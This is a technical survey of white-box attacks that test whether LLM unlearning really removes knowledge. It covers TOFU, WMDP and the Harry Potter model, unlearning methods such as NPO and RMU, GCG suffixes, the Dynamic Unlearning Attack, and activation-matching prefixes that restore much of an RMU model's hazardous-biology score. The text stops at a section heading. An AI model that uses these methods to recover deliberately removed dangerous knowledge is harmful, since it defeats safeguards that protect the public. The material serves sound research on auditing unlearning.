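# Optimized token and embedding-space attacks on language model unlearning

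## Unlearned models, their benchmarks and white-box attacks

Machine unlearning edits a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. Developers train large language models on text scraped in bulk from the web, and some of that text is private, copyrighted or dangerous. The clean remedy is to delete those documents and retrain from scratch, but this takes a lot of compute. Pretraining Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, took about 184,000 GPU-hours, according to *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023). Unlearning methods aim for the same result with a short period of extra training.

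One way to test whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model is to attack the edited model. An attacker who has the weights can use the model's gradients, which are also used in training, to search for an input that brings the missing knowledge back. That input may be a string of words and word fragments, or a list of numbers that corresponds to no text. If the search succeeds, either the knowledge was still in the weights or the search wrote the answer into the input, and the main difficulty is telling which.

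### The retraining standard

Unlearning should make a model lose one part of its training data, the forget set, and keep the rest, the retain set. The usual goal, as stated in *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), is for the edited model to behave like a model trained only on the retain set. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, writes this as minimizing the distance D(p, p*) over the output distributions p that an unlearning method can reach, where p* is the output distribution of the retrained model.

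Retraining a model without the forget set meets the standard for unlearning exactly. Approximate unlearning only requires a model to be close to the retrained one, within some bounded error. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that most approximate unlearning algorithms don't formally guarantee even that. Because developers seldom retrain, researchers often compare the unlearned model with a never-trained reference, which is any comparable model that never saw the forget set.

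By the strict definition, an unlearned model should be indistinguishable from a model retrained without the forget set. When asked about a person it never read about, a retrained model usually makes a fluent but wrong guess. A model that answers such questions with "I don't know" or gibberish is easy to tell from the retrained model, so it does not meet the definition.

The definition also has a gap because it compares only outputs, and in practice only those for the questions the evaluator thought to ask. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, object that a model's outputs can show no sign of the forgotten material while the weights still store it. This is likely because most methods use fine-tuning to change the output of the model or of one of its layers. Preventing a question from retrieving a stored fact produces that change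 just as well as erasing the fact, and probably takes a smaller adjustment to the weights.

The experiments by Łucki and colleagues are hard to explain unless unlearning blocks access to knowledge without removing it. They took Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, in a version edited to remove hazardous biology. On a four-option test of such knowledge, the original scored 64.4% and the edited version 29.9%. Fine-tuning the edited model on ten samples from the retain set, which by construction does not overlap with the forget set, raised its score to 61.6%. Ten samples of harmless text cannot teach a model that much specialist biology. In a second experiment, they left the weights alone and subtracted one direction from the activations (the vectors that pass between layers) at each layer, which brought the score to 64.7%. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*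 (2024) reports that questions in Russian very easily draw out facts about the books from the Harry Potter model.

Ren and colleagues divide unlearning methods into those that try to remove the knowledge and those that leave it in the model and restrict the output. The second kind may be good enough for a company that serves a model through an interface it controls, but it is a poor response to a legal demand for deletion and a weak safeguard for a model whose weights anyone can download.

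### Who's Harry Potter

Three test beds recur in the work on attacks, and they differ in what they allow a researcher to conclude.

Eldan and Russinovich, then both at Microsoft, made the oldest of these models by trying to remove the Harry Potter books from the chat version of Llama-2-7B. For every token in the books (a token is a word or word fragment, which the model processes and predicts one at a time), they tried to estimate what a model never trained on them would have predicted, and trained towards that. They rejected the more obvious approach of penalizing the model whenever it correctly predicts the next token of the books. In a sentence where Harry introduces himself, that penalty would mostly damage the model's ability to handle the phrase "my name is".

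They combined two devices. The first is a "reinforced" copy of the model, which they trained further on the books until it completed even neutral sentences with Harry Potter material. Tokens whose scores rise from the baseline model to the reinforced one are the suspicious ones, and a simple formula pushes them down:

v(generic) = v(baseline) − α · ReLU(v(reinforced) − v(baseline))

Each v is the list of scores for all possible next tokens, ReLU keeps the increases and sets everything else to zero, and α was 5. The method also uses a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions specific to the books, each with a generic substitute that GPT-4 proposed, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". The baseline model's predictions on the passage with these substitutions supply the baseline scores in the formula. Unlearning took roughly 150 gradient steps on the original text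 with the resulting labels, or about one GPU-hour.

On 300 test prompts, a score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The largest drop on seven general benchmarks was from 0.440 to 0.414. When asked who Harry Potter is, the edited model describes a British actor, writer and director. Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks (the model still included Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools) and released the model so that others could attack it. They said their goal was to break the link between the entity "Harry Potter" and the entity "magic", which is different from erasing the books from the model.

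The model has defects as a benchmark. Its makers never published a complete dataset, according to Chen and colleagues, who assembled one for their own attacks from passages on the model's download page and twenty question-and-answer pairs they generated with Llama-2. Results from different attack papers may therefore be based on different questions. The model also has no never-trained reference to compare it with, because there is no matching Llama-2 without Harry Potter in its training data.

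### TOFU

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, solved the reference problem by using invented facts. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers for each, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and a smaller model on all of them. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Because the model learned these facts only from the fine-tuning data, anyone can build the ideal result by fine-tuning the same base model on the remaining authors only.

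The benchmark's measure of success follows the retraining standard closely. For each question about a forgotten author, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to five false answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one, with a correction for length. They then compare the unlearned model's ratios with the reference's using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. The test's p-value is the "forget quality", and a value above 0.05 means the test finds no significant difference between the two models. On Llama-2-7B, none of the four methods they tried scored above 0.01 when forgetting 1% of the data.

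*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed of the field. TOFU is also useful for studying attacks because the plain base model was not trained on any of the dataset's 200 authors and can serve as a control. However, Chen and colleagues caution that the dataset has been public since 2024, so models released later may have been trained on it.

### WMDP

The third test bed covers knowledge that people want removed for safety reasons. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) commissioned specialists to write multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and topics closely related to it, so that the public test does not serve as a manual. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the conference version has 3,668. Unlearning work uses the biology part (1,273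 questions) and the cybersecurity part (1,987).

Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The evaluator takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so a model that would refuse to write an answer still gets a score. The forget set is separate from the questions. For biology it is a collection of research papers, and an unlearning method has to generalize from the papers to the questions.

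Łucki and colleagues report mainly on biology, where the gap between original and edited models is much wider than in cybersecurity. Even there, 25% is a convenient but imprecise floor. A model that never read the forget documents could still beat chance by using general biology and eliminating implausible options, and WMDP provides no retrained model for measuring by how much. The edited Zephyr's 29.9% is already about four standard errors above chance. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but this holds only if the editing removed knowledge.

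### Gradient ascent and NPO

Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text by raising the probability of each next token. Gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set. If p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after question x, the method minimizes the average of

log p(y|x)

over the forget set. It remains one of the most widely adopted methods, according to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), and it has an ugly flaw. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the optimizer can always gain by making an already improbable answer more improbable still, and the push on the weights does not fade. Zhang and colleagues call the outcome "catastrophic collapse". In their run on the smallest TOFU task, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell away sharply. Many variants add a second loss on the retain set to hold the rest of the model in place,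 which helps but does not cure the problem.

Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, changes the loss so that the push weakens as the answer disappears. It borrows from preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse half. With p₀ for the original model's probability and β for a positive constant, the loss is the average over the forget set of

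(2/β) · log(1 + (p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))^β)

The bracket can never drop below 1, so the loss can never drop below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of plain gradient ascent times a weight

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start p equals p₀ and W is 1, so gradient ascent and NPO take the same first step. If β is 0.1 and the probability of an answer has fallen ten-billion-fold, which is a little more than a halving at each token of a thirty-token answer, W is about 0.18. Zhang and colleagues prove for logistic regression, a simplified setting, that the weights drift from their starting point linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. On TOFU, NPO with a retain loss was the only method they tested that made the model forget 10% of the authors with a forget quality above 0.05 and kept most of the model's usefulness.

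SimNPO, a later simplification by Fan and colleagues, removes the original model from this loss and instead divides the log-probability by the length of the answer. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) uses the model's own estimate of which continuations show expertise in a topic, and trains low-rank weight updates to make those continuations less likely.

### RMU and the noise it leaves

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, is the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, and it ignores the output altogether. It acts on the activations at one chosen layer. Write h(t) for the activation at token t in the model under training, h₀(t) for the same activation in a frozen copy of the original, and ‖·‖² for squared length. The loss is

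mean over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · mean over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

In the first term, u is a fixed random unit vector and c scales it. Minimizing this term moves the activations of every token in hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, cu, which leaves the later layers without useful input. The second term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values, and α sets its weight. Training updates only the chosen layer and the two before it, which keeps the compute low.

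RMU is sensitive to the choice of c. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) finds that RMU works when c exceeds the typical length of the activations on forget-set text. It proposes a variant, Adaptive RMU, that scales c to each sample's original activations.

Łucki and colleagues examined how this affects activations inside Zephyr-7B, where layer 7 is the last that RMU changed. They fed in a biology question containing the word "virulence" and compared the activations of its tokens with one another. The activations looked ordinary until the fragment "vir". From "vir" onwards, nearly all of them pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), even for harmless words later in the sentence. Once one suspicious token triggers the noise, it continues for the rest of the text.

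The switch responds to keywords, regardless of the user's intent. When asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the edited model began with sound advice about washing hands but degenerated into repeated fragments within a few lines. Supplying the first part of a correct answer did not help it recover. An attack on an RMU model therefore has to keep the switch from turning on, which attacks designed to overcome refusals did not have to do.

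### Tokens and vectors

What an attacker can change depends on how text enters a model. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in Llama-2 has 32,000 entries. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words are split into pieces, such as "Herm" and "ione" for "Hermione". The tokenizer also has two tokens for "Harry", depending on whether a space precedes the name.

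The model then replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding, from a table called the embedding matrix. In Llama-2-7B, each embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers. Every later computation uses these vectors, and nothing in the network checks that they came from the table. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can therefore skip the lookup and insert any 4,096 numbers.

An attack that optimizes embedding vectors has much more freedom than one that optimizes tokens. A choice among 32,000 tokens carries about 15 bits of information. A sequence of twenty tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to try, but each is still a string that a person could type. Embedding vectors don't have to correspond to any string, and because they vary smoothly, gradient descent works on them directly. It doesn't work directly on tokens because a small step away from one token's embedding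 gives a vector that matches no token.

### The general attack

Both kinds of attack assume white-box access, meaning the attacker can read the model's weights, activations and gradients. RMU's developers considered a weaker attacker who can only send queries to a company's interface. Łucki and colleagues argue that white-box access gives a better view of what the weights still contain and is realistic for models with public weights.

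The attacker keeps the weights fixed and looks for an extra input a that minimizes

−log P(target | question, a)

The target is the text that the attacker wants the model to produce. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it. The loss is the negative log of that probability, so it is a sum with one term per target token. Ordinary training minimizes the same loss by adjusting the weights, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts part of the text.

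The attacker places an initial *a* before or after the question, runs the model, and computes the loss, which measures how improbable the target is. Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients in training, then continues past the first layer to the input and gives the effect on the loss of changing each vector of *a*. The attacker changes *a* to lower the loss and repeats the process, often for thousands of steps. The model then generates text freely with the final *a* in place, and the attacker checks the output.

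A token attack restricts the adversarial input to tokens from the vocabulary. The best-known token attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to propose single-token swaps, which it then tests one by one. An embedding-space attack optimizes the embedding vectors directly, as *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) did against the Harry Potter model. The optimized vectors form a soft prompt, and researchers count its length in soft tokens.

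The objective leaves the choice of target to the attacker, and the choice matters a great deal. A target such as "Sure, here is the answer" contains no facts, so any correct fact that follows it must come from another source. The target can also be a set of internal activations, such as those of the original model on the same question. If the target is the correct answer itself, the optimization uses that answer from the first step, and a soft prompt with thousands of adjustable numbers has more than enough capacity to store it.

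## Gradient search for adversarial tokens, and why it first failed

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) to break models that refuse harmful requests. Such a model still has the knowledge needed to answer, so the attacker only needs to get past the refusal, whereas an unlearned model may no longer have that knowledge.

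### One step of GCG

GCG writes each token of the suffix as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary token, all zero except for a 1 at the token in use. Multiplying this list by the embedding matrix picks out the token's embedding. Because this is ordinary arithmetic, the loss has a gradient with respect to every entry of the list, including the zeros. One backward pass therefore gives a number for every vocabulary token at every position, which makes 640,000 numbers for a 20-token suffix on Llama-2. If g(b) is the entry for token b at some position, the estimated effect of replacing the current token a with b is

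change in loss ≈ g(b) − g(a)

The term g(a) is the same for all candidates at that position, so the most negative values of g(b) mark the most promising replacements. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used in their main comparison, one step then runs as follows:

1. At each of the 20 positions, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative entries, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
2. Draw 512 of these swaps at random.
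3. Run the model on each of the 512 altered suffixes and compute the exact loss.
4. Keep the altered suffix with the lowest loss and compute a new gradient.

After 500 steps the attack has tested about 256,000 suffixes. Measuring every possible single-token swap would take 640,000 runs of the model at each step. The algorithm adopts the best candidate in each batch even when the previous suffix was better, so the loss can go up.

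Drawing random replacements from all positions makes GCG much more effective than AutoPrompt, an earlier method that picks one position first and tests replacements only there. With the same number of runs per step, GCG made Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, output an exact target string in 88 of 100 cases, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt.

That success rate is a problem for using GCG to look for forgotten knowledge. The target strings in this benchmark averaged 16 tokens, which is long enough for a short factual answer, and the user's prompt consisted entirely of adversarial tokens. If twenty nonsense tokens can make a model output a chosen sentence, then an attack that targets the correct answer may succeed by supplying that answer rather than retrieving it from the model.

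### Why the gradient only approximates a swap

A small example with invented numbers shows why GCG measures the exact loss at all. Suppose that an embedding is a single number e, instead of a list of 4,096, and that the loss is

L(e) = 2 + (e − 1)²

The current token, "lamp", has embedding 0, where the loss is 3 and the slope is −2. The gradient entry for any token is the slope times that token's embedding. Adding this entry to the current loss gives the estimated loss for that token.

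| Token (invented) | Embedding | Gradient entry | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (current) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| river | 3 | −6 | −3 | 6 |
| seven | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| green | −1 | +2 | 5 | 6 |

The gradient ranks "river" first and predicts a loss of −3, which is impossible because the negative log of a probability cannot be below zero. "River" actually doubles the loss. A shortlist of two would contain "river" and "seven", and GCG would choose "seven" after computing the exact loss for each. With a shortlist of one, GCG would choose "river" and the loss would rise.

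The estimate goes wrong because it uses the slope of the loss at the current embedding, while a swap jumps to a distant one. It is accurate when the jump is short or the loss is nearly linear, and neither is true for a language model. The shortlist is therefore only a set of guesses, which must be better than random picks from the vocabulary for the method to work.

### Two prompts and 2,500 steps

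Li and colleagues ran the first GCG test on WMDP unlearning in the same paper that introduced the benchmark. The first version of their method, which later became RMU, was called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). CUT shifted each original activation by a "control vector", whereas RMU steers activations towards one fixed vector. The control vector is the difference between the model's activations when a prompt describes it as a novice in a topic and when a prompt describes it as an expert. On Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters, CUT lowered the biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%.

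For the attack, they took one question from the biology set and one from the cybersecurity set and reworded both so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. They also removed the four options, because GCG needs a target of several tokens and a multiple-choice answer is a single letter. The suffix had 20 tokens. The target was the opening of an answer, which repeated words from the question but gave none of the facts asked for. Zou and colleagues had recommended this kind of target for refusals. A full answer ties the attack to one wording, and a bare "Sure" is too unspecific, since a suffix that changes the subject to a joke also makes "Sure" more probable.

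The attack succeeded on the original model within 50 steps for both questions. The edited model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. Li and colleagues called the experiment qualitative and its outcome "a signal towards the resilience of CUT". Elsewhere in the paper, they stated more firmly that adversarial attacks cannot recover the unlearned knowledge.

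Two prompts are too few to support that conclusion. An attack that works on half of all questions will fail on both of two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time. At the 95% level, two failures rule out only success rates above 78%. The comparison with the original model is also weaker evidence than it looks. GCG had to remove a refusal on the original model, which is what Zou and colleagues designed it for, but it had to restore normal processing of the question on the edited one. Nobody had shown that GCG could do this even where the knowledge was intact. The attack also had to elicit fluent text to succeed, whereas WMDP scores a model by which of four letters it gives the highest probability, so a suffix could have restored the right letter and still counted as a failure.

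In the same paper, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct option from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, which suggests that the knowledge had been removed. But when the researchers fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on cybersecurity text, its score recovered, which suggests that the knowledge had survived. The recovery does not prove this, because the text may have taught the model some of what it regained.

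### A layer that stops responding to the suffix

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* offers an explanation for GCG's failure on RMU models. It starts from an assumption about what successful RMU training does: at the chosen layer, the activation of every token in a hazardous text becomes

h = c·u + ε

where c·u is RMU's fixed target vector and ε is a small random error. GCG's gradient has to pass through this layer on its way back to the suffix. By the chain rule, it is a product of two factors: how the loss changes with h, and how h changes with the suffix tokens. Since c and u were fixed before unlearning began, the second factor is close to zero for every token. The 640,000 gradient entries then reflect mostly the leftover error ε, and the shortlist is little better than a random draw.

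The assumption also makes GCG's third step as uninformative as its first. The later layers receive information about the text only through h, so if no swap changes h, no swap changes the exact loss either. Any search that began at such a point would find the same flat loss, with or without gradients.

The argument is theoretical, and the paper reports no GCG run in its main text, so it is unclear how well real models fit the assumption. The paper treats the failed attack by Li and colleagues as implicit confirmation, but CUT doesn't clearly fit the assumption. Its target was the original activation plus a shift, and the original activation still depends on the input. The shift, which had a multiplier of 50, may have been large enough to make that dependence negligible, but this is a guess.

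The assumption also fails at the start of a question, because the noise that Łucki and colleagues measured begins only at the first suspicious token. In these models, each token can be influenced only by the tokens before it. A suffix therefore cannot change what happens at the question's tokens, and its own tokens come after the noise has begun. Text placed before the question avoids both problems.

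### Hiding from one optimizer

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* presents the missing gradient as a strength of RMU because it makes attacks harder. Łucki and colleagues reply that this sort of noise can make unlearning look more robust than it is, because it easily disrupts standard GCG. Their own attack, enhanced GCG, moved the adversarial tokens to the front and changed the loss. It raised the RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 53.9% without changing the model's weights, which shows that the first attack failed because of a weakness in the optimizer.

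Computer vision researchers had already encountered this problem. An attacker can fool an image classifier by changing an image's pixels slightly in the direction the gradient indicates. A defence can resist this attack just by making the gradient useless to the attacker, even though images that fool the classifier still exist. This is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, all of which their authors had tested against white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the other partly.

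Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes. Some defences include a step with no proper derivative, some add randomness when the model runs, and some make the computation so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. RMU's effect resembles that of the third, but it arises because one layer's output has become nearly constant. Where a step had no usable derivative, they ran the real network forwards and computed the gradient through a smooth substitute. Enhanced GCG likewise gives the search a different signal to follow without changing the model.

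Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of a masked gradient:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradient beats one that has it.
- Random search succeeds where the gradient fails.
- A much larger allowed change to the image does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied classifiers that inject random noise and concluded that the five signs miss some cases of masking, so their absence does not rule it out.

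The last sign on the list does not carry over to unlearning. An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, so the optimizer must have caused any failure. An attack on an unlearned model can also fail because the knowledge is gone. Even complete success does not show that the model kept the knowledge if the attack's target contains the answer. A failed token attack on an unlearned model is therefore harder to interpret than a failed attack on an image classifier. In both fields, one working attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but failed attacks cannot establish robustness, however many there are.

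### The Dynamic Unlearning Attack

NPO creates no layer of constant activations, and suffix attacks have done better against it. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) used GCG to attack ten copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and named their method the Dynamic Unlearning Attack. They had trained each copy with NPO to forget a different target from RWKU, a benchmark in which models must forget famous people such as Stephen King.

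Yuan and colleagues' attack searches for a universal suffix, one string that works on many questions, as Zou and colleagues' extension of GCG had already done. At each step, the algorithm sums the gradients from all the questions to shortlist candidates, then sums the losses to choose the best one. A suffix that Zou and colleagues fitted to 25 harmful requests worked on 84 of 100 new ones against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Yuan and colleagues instead optimized the suffix to produce a response that contains the forgotten knowledge, rather than an affirmative opening, so the attacker needs questions with correct answers.

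The experiment has three settings, which differ in what the attacker can train on. In the easiest, the attacker optimizes on the test questions themselves. In a harder one, the attacker knows which person the model has unlearned but must train on other questions about them, which GPT-4 writes. In the hardest, the attacker trains on questions about other people, using five additional unlearned models. Yuan and colleagues ran each setting twice, computing the loss once on the unlearned model and once on the model before unlearning. For comparison, they had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite the questions in a manipulative style, the most effective of RWKU's nine manual attacks.

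The 55.2% in Yuan and colleagues' abstract is probably the average score under attack, although they describe it as the share of questions in which the attack recovers unlearned knowledge. Their introduction gives 54%, which Ren and colleagues repeat in their survey, and that is also unlikely to be a share of questions. The plotted results are ROUGE-L recall scores, which measure how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's output. Models unlearned with plain NPO averaged 40.3 on the forget-set questions without an attack, and the largest gain from any suffix was 15.25 points, which would bring that average to about 55. The original model averaged 76.9, so the best suffix closed about two-fifths of the gap between the unlearned and original models.

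Even that gain may not come entirely from the weights. In the easiest setting, the optimizer uses the answers to the test questions directly, and one published example suggests how an answer can leak into the suffix. Asked where Stephen King's family settled when he was eleven, the unlearned model correctly names Durham, Maine, when given a suffix that ends in the first three letters of "Durham". This could be chance, but the loss falls whenever a correct answer becomes more probable, and including part of the town's name in the suffix is an easy way to make that happen. The same suffix also drew out the title of a King collection, *Different Seasons*, which does not appear in the suffix.

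Suffixes trained on other people are better evidence because they are unlikely to contain facts about the person in the test. These suffixes produced smaller gains, though those from Yuan and colleagues still did better than the rewritten questions. Some doubt remains because a suffix can also change the length or style of an answer, and longer answers tend to score higher on recall. A model never trained on text about the person would show how much of the gain comes from style, but for Stephen King, any ordinary model trained on web text will have had such text in its training data.

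Suffixes that Yuan and colleagues optimized on the original model worked almost as well on the unlearned models as suffixes optimized on those models directly. When the attacker had to train on other questions about the same person, the suffixes from the original model worked slightly better. This attack still requires the original model's weights, so Ren and colleagues go too far in describing it as recovery with no access to model parameters. An attacker could realistically have those weights if a company released a model openly and later served an edited version through an interface. The transfer also suggests that NPO leaves much of the original model's processing in place.

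One warning sign of gradient masking is that an attack that doesn't use the target's gradient beats one that does. Here the advantage was small and appeared in only one of three settings, and overfitting could explain it just as well. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes became somewhat less effective against other models when the search ran too long, and a suffix optimized on an unlearned model may similarly overfit the training questions.

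Later work has extended token attacks to other unlearning methods. Ren and colleagues describe a study by To and colleagues that used GCG to test whether models had forgotten their data. In that study, larger models leaked more, and task arithmetic leaked more than gradient ascent. Task arithmetic trains an assistant model to capture the forget set's effect on the weights, then subtracts that effect from the original model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, still lists the Dynamic Unlearning Attack among the tests for recovered knowledge, alongside fine-tuning and soft prompts, but describes the evaluation by Łucki and colleagues as the most comprehensive. Yuan and colleagues later trained models against perturbed activations, a defence they call latent adversarial unlearning, which roughly halved the gains from their suffixes.

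## Prefixes that match the original model's activations

Enhanced GCG changes the position of the adversarial tokens and the objective that the search optimizes. Łucki and colleagues built it from FLRT, a variant of GCG that Thompson and Sklar wrote for models trained to refuse. The attack is universal, meaning that the search produces one string of at least 100 tokens that goes before every question in the test.

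### A loss on activations

FLRT needs a copy of the attacked model that the attacker has fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It then searches for a string that makes the attacked model's activations resemble the copy's. When attacking an unlearned model, the attacker can use the model from before unlearning instead of training a copy. Łucki and colleagues used the original Zephyr-7B.

The attack works on a text with four parts: the prefix, the question, a target of 10 tokens, and 25 further tokens on which it compares activations. The original model writes the last two parts, which are the first 35 tokens of its own answer. Let h(l, t) be the activation at token t after layer l in the unlearned model, and h₀(l, t) the same activation in the original model. The loss on activations is

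mean over layers l and tokens t of ‖h(l, t) − h₀(l, t)‖²

where both models read the same text, prefix included.

Plain GCG optimizes only for a particular opening to the answer. Łucki and colleagues call this approach "doomed to fail" because an RMU model does not recover even when given the start of a correct answer. The new loss optimizes for the internal state from which the original model answers. It also gives the search a more detailed signal, since a target string yields one number per token and an activation has thousands.

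In FLRT's version of the loss, the compliant copy reads the question without the adversarial string, so its activations stay fixed during the search. Łucki and colleagues gave the original model the prefix as well, so the target activations changed with the prefix. This helps because a long string of nonsense changes the activations of any model that reads it. Suppose, for illustration, that an activation is a single number, and that at some token the original model's activation is 1 for the question alone and 3 with a certain prefix. If the same prefix also brings the unlearned model to 3, it has undone the unlearning at that token. Comparing with the fixed value of 1 still gives a loss of (3 − 1)² = 4, while comparing with the original model's new value of 3 gives 0.

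A weakness of the moving version is that a prefix also scores 0 if it moves both models' activations to 9, even if neither model can then answer the question. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that activations may drift from their original values, but they found that the moving comparison worked much better in practice.

### Changes made for RMU

RMU's noise starts at the first suspicious word, so the adversarial tokens have to come before that word. A prefix can change how the model processes the word and may keep the noise from starting.

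For other unlearning methods, the attack compares activations only on the last 25 tokens. In an RMU model, the noise usually starts well before those tokens, inside the question, so Łucki and colleagues also compared activations on the question and the target. They gave early tokens more weight, with weights falling from 2 to 1, because an early mismatch spreads to later tokens, while fixing a late token doesn't correct earlier ones.

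For RMU, the loss covers layers 5, 6 and 7, the three layers that unlearning changed, with multipliers that keep their contributions equal. Including layers 5 and 6 may also ease the problem of the missing gradient, because RMU pushes only the output of layer 7 towards a constant vector. If layers 5 and 6 still respond to the prefix, a loss measured there has a usable gradient even where layer 7 no longer does. Łucki and colleagues do not make this argument, and they report no gradient measurements that would test it.

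The minimum of 100 tokens comes from Thompson and Sklar, who had found that strings of that length work better. A 100-token string gives the search five times as many single-token swaps as GCG's usual 20 tokens. Łucki and colleagues also optimized a prefix on an easy prompt and used it to start the search on harder prompts. A good starting point matters on RMU because if the search begins in the noise, swapping tokens may not change the loss. They dropped FLRT's fluency term, which favours strings that read like natural text, because readability was irrelevant to what they wanted to measure.

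They optimized the prefix on six WMDP questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model got wrong. They then tested it on the whole benchmark, where a few leaked answers could hardly affect the score.

The loss requires the original model or a good substitute. For Zephyr, the original is public. If a developer releases only the unlearned version, Łucki and colleagues suggest making a substitute by fine-tuning the protection away. But the fine-tuned model already answers the questions better than the unlearned model does with a prefix, so an attacker who has it gains little from the prefix. The prefix is still useful against a copy that someone else hosts, where the attacker controls only the text. It also appeals to auditors because it doesn't change the weights.

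### The scores, with and without a chat template

On WMDP-Bio, the prefix closed about 70% of the accuracy gap between the RMU model and the original, and 47% of the gap for NPO. Łucki and colleagues had also trained a version of Zephyr to refuse such questions, using a preference-training method called DPO. The prefix raised that model's accuracy from 27.9% to 49.0%, closing a share of the gap between those for RMU and NPO. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the attack. A chat template is the set of markers that a chat model expects around the user's message and its own reply.

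| Test and format | Original model | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, no template | 64.4 | 29.9 → 53.9 | 29.5 → 46.0 |
| Biology, chat template | 63.5 | 31.7 → 51.4 | 32.5 → 49.4 |
| Cybersecurity, no template | 42.6 | 27.7 → 35.3 | 32.7 → 37.0 |
| Cybersecurity, chat template | 41.8 | 28.9 → 33.0 | 31.1 → 36.0 |

The cybersecurity gains look small, but there was much less to recover. The original model scores only 42.6%, so even a perfect attack could add only about 15 points for RMU and 10 for NPO. Without the template, the prefix recovered roughly half of the RMU gap and a little over two-fifths of the NPO gap.

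Łucki and colleagues do not report how the original model scores with the prefix in front of the question. A hundred tokens of nonsense might lower its score by several points too. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether the 10 points still not recovered for RMU on biology reflect lost knowledge, an imperfect search, or a prefix that would lower any model's score.

Several prefixes worked only with the chat template or only without it. In the most extreme case, the same prefix scored 51.4% with the template and 31.2% without, barely above the unattacked model's score. An evaluator who tested that prefix only without the template would have concluded that the attack had failed. The table also gives 51.4% as the RMU score for biology with the template, so its two RMU scores for biology probably come from different prefixes.

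### The right letter and the wrong words

WMDP scores only the choice of letter, so a model can do well without writing a coherent sentence. Łucki and colleagues therefore checked whether prefixes also restored coherent writing. They collected 24 prefixes optimized against the RMU model, with a wide range of WMDP scores, and had the model generate 50 tokens after each question. They measured the perplexity of this text under the original Zephyr. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, so gibberish scores high.

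Among prefixes that scored below about 40% on WMDP, text fluency rose with accuracy. Above that score, this relationship no longer held. With the chat template, the most accurate prefixes did not produce the most fluent text, and the most fluent prefixes varied widely in accuracy. Łucki and colleagues found it fairly easy to get an RMU model to talk coherently about a WMDP question again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

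This may be because the model picks a letter in one step but needs dozens to write an answer in prose. Łucki and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in RMU models, in which a mildly suspicious word in the output triggers some noise, and the text that follows triggers more. A prefix could suppress the noise long enough for the model to choose the right letter, but fail to suppress it a sentence later.

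The 53.9% overstates the practical risk from such a prefix, because a person who wants instructions has little use for a letter. The letter is still enough as evidence about the weights. Fluency is a poor measure, because a judge that rewards confident, cooperative answers would also reward fluent nonsense.

### Editing the question instead

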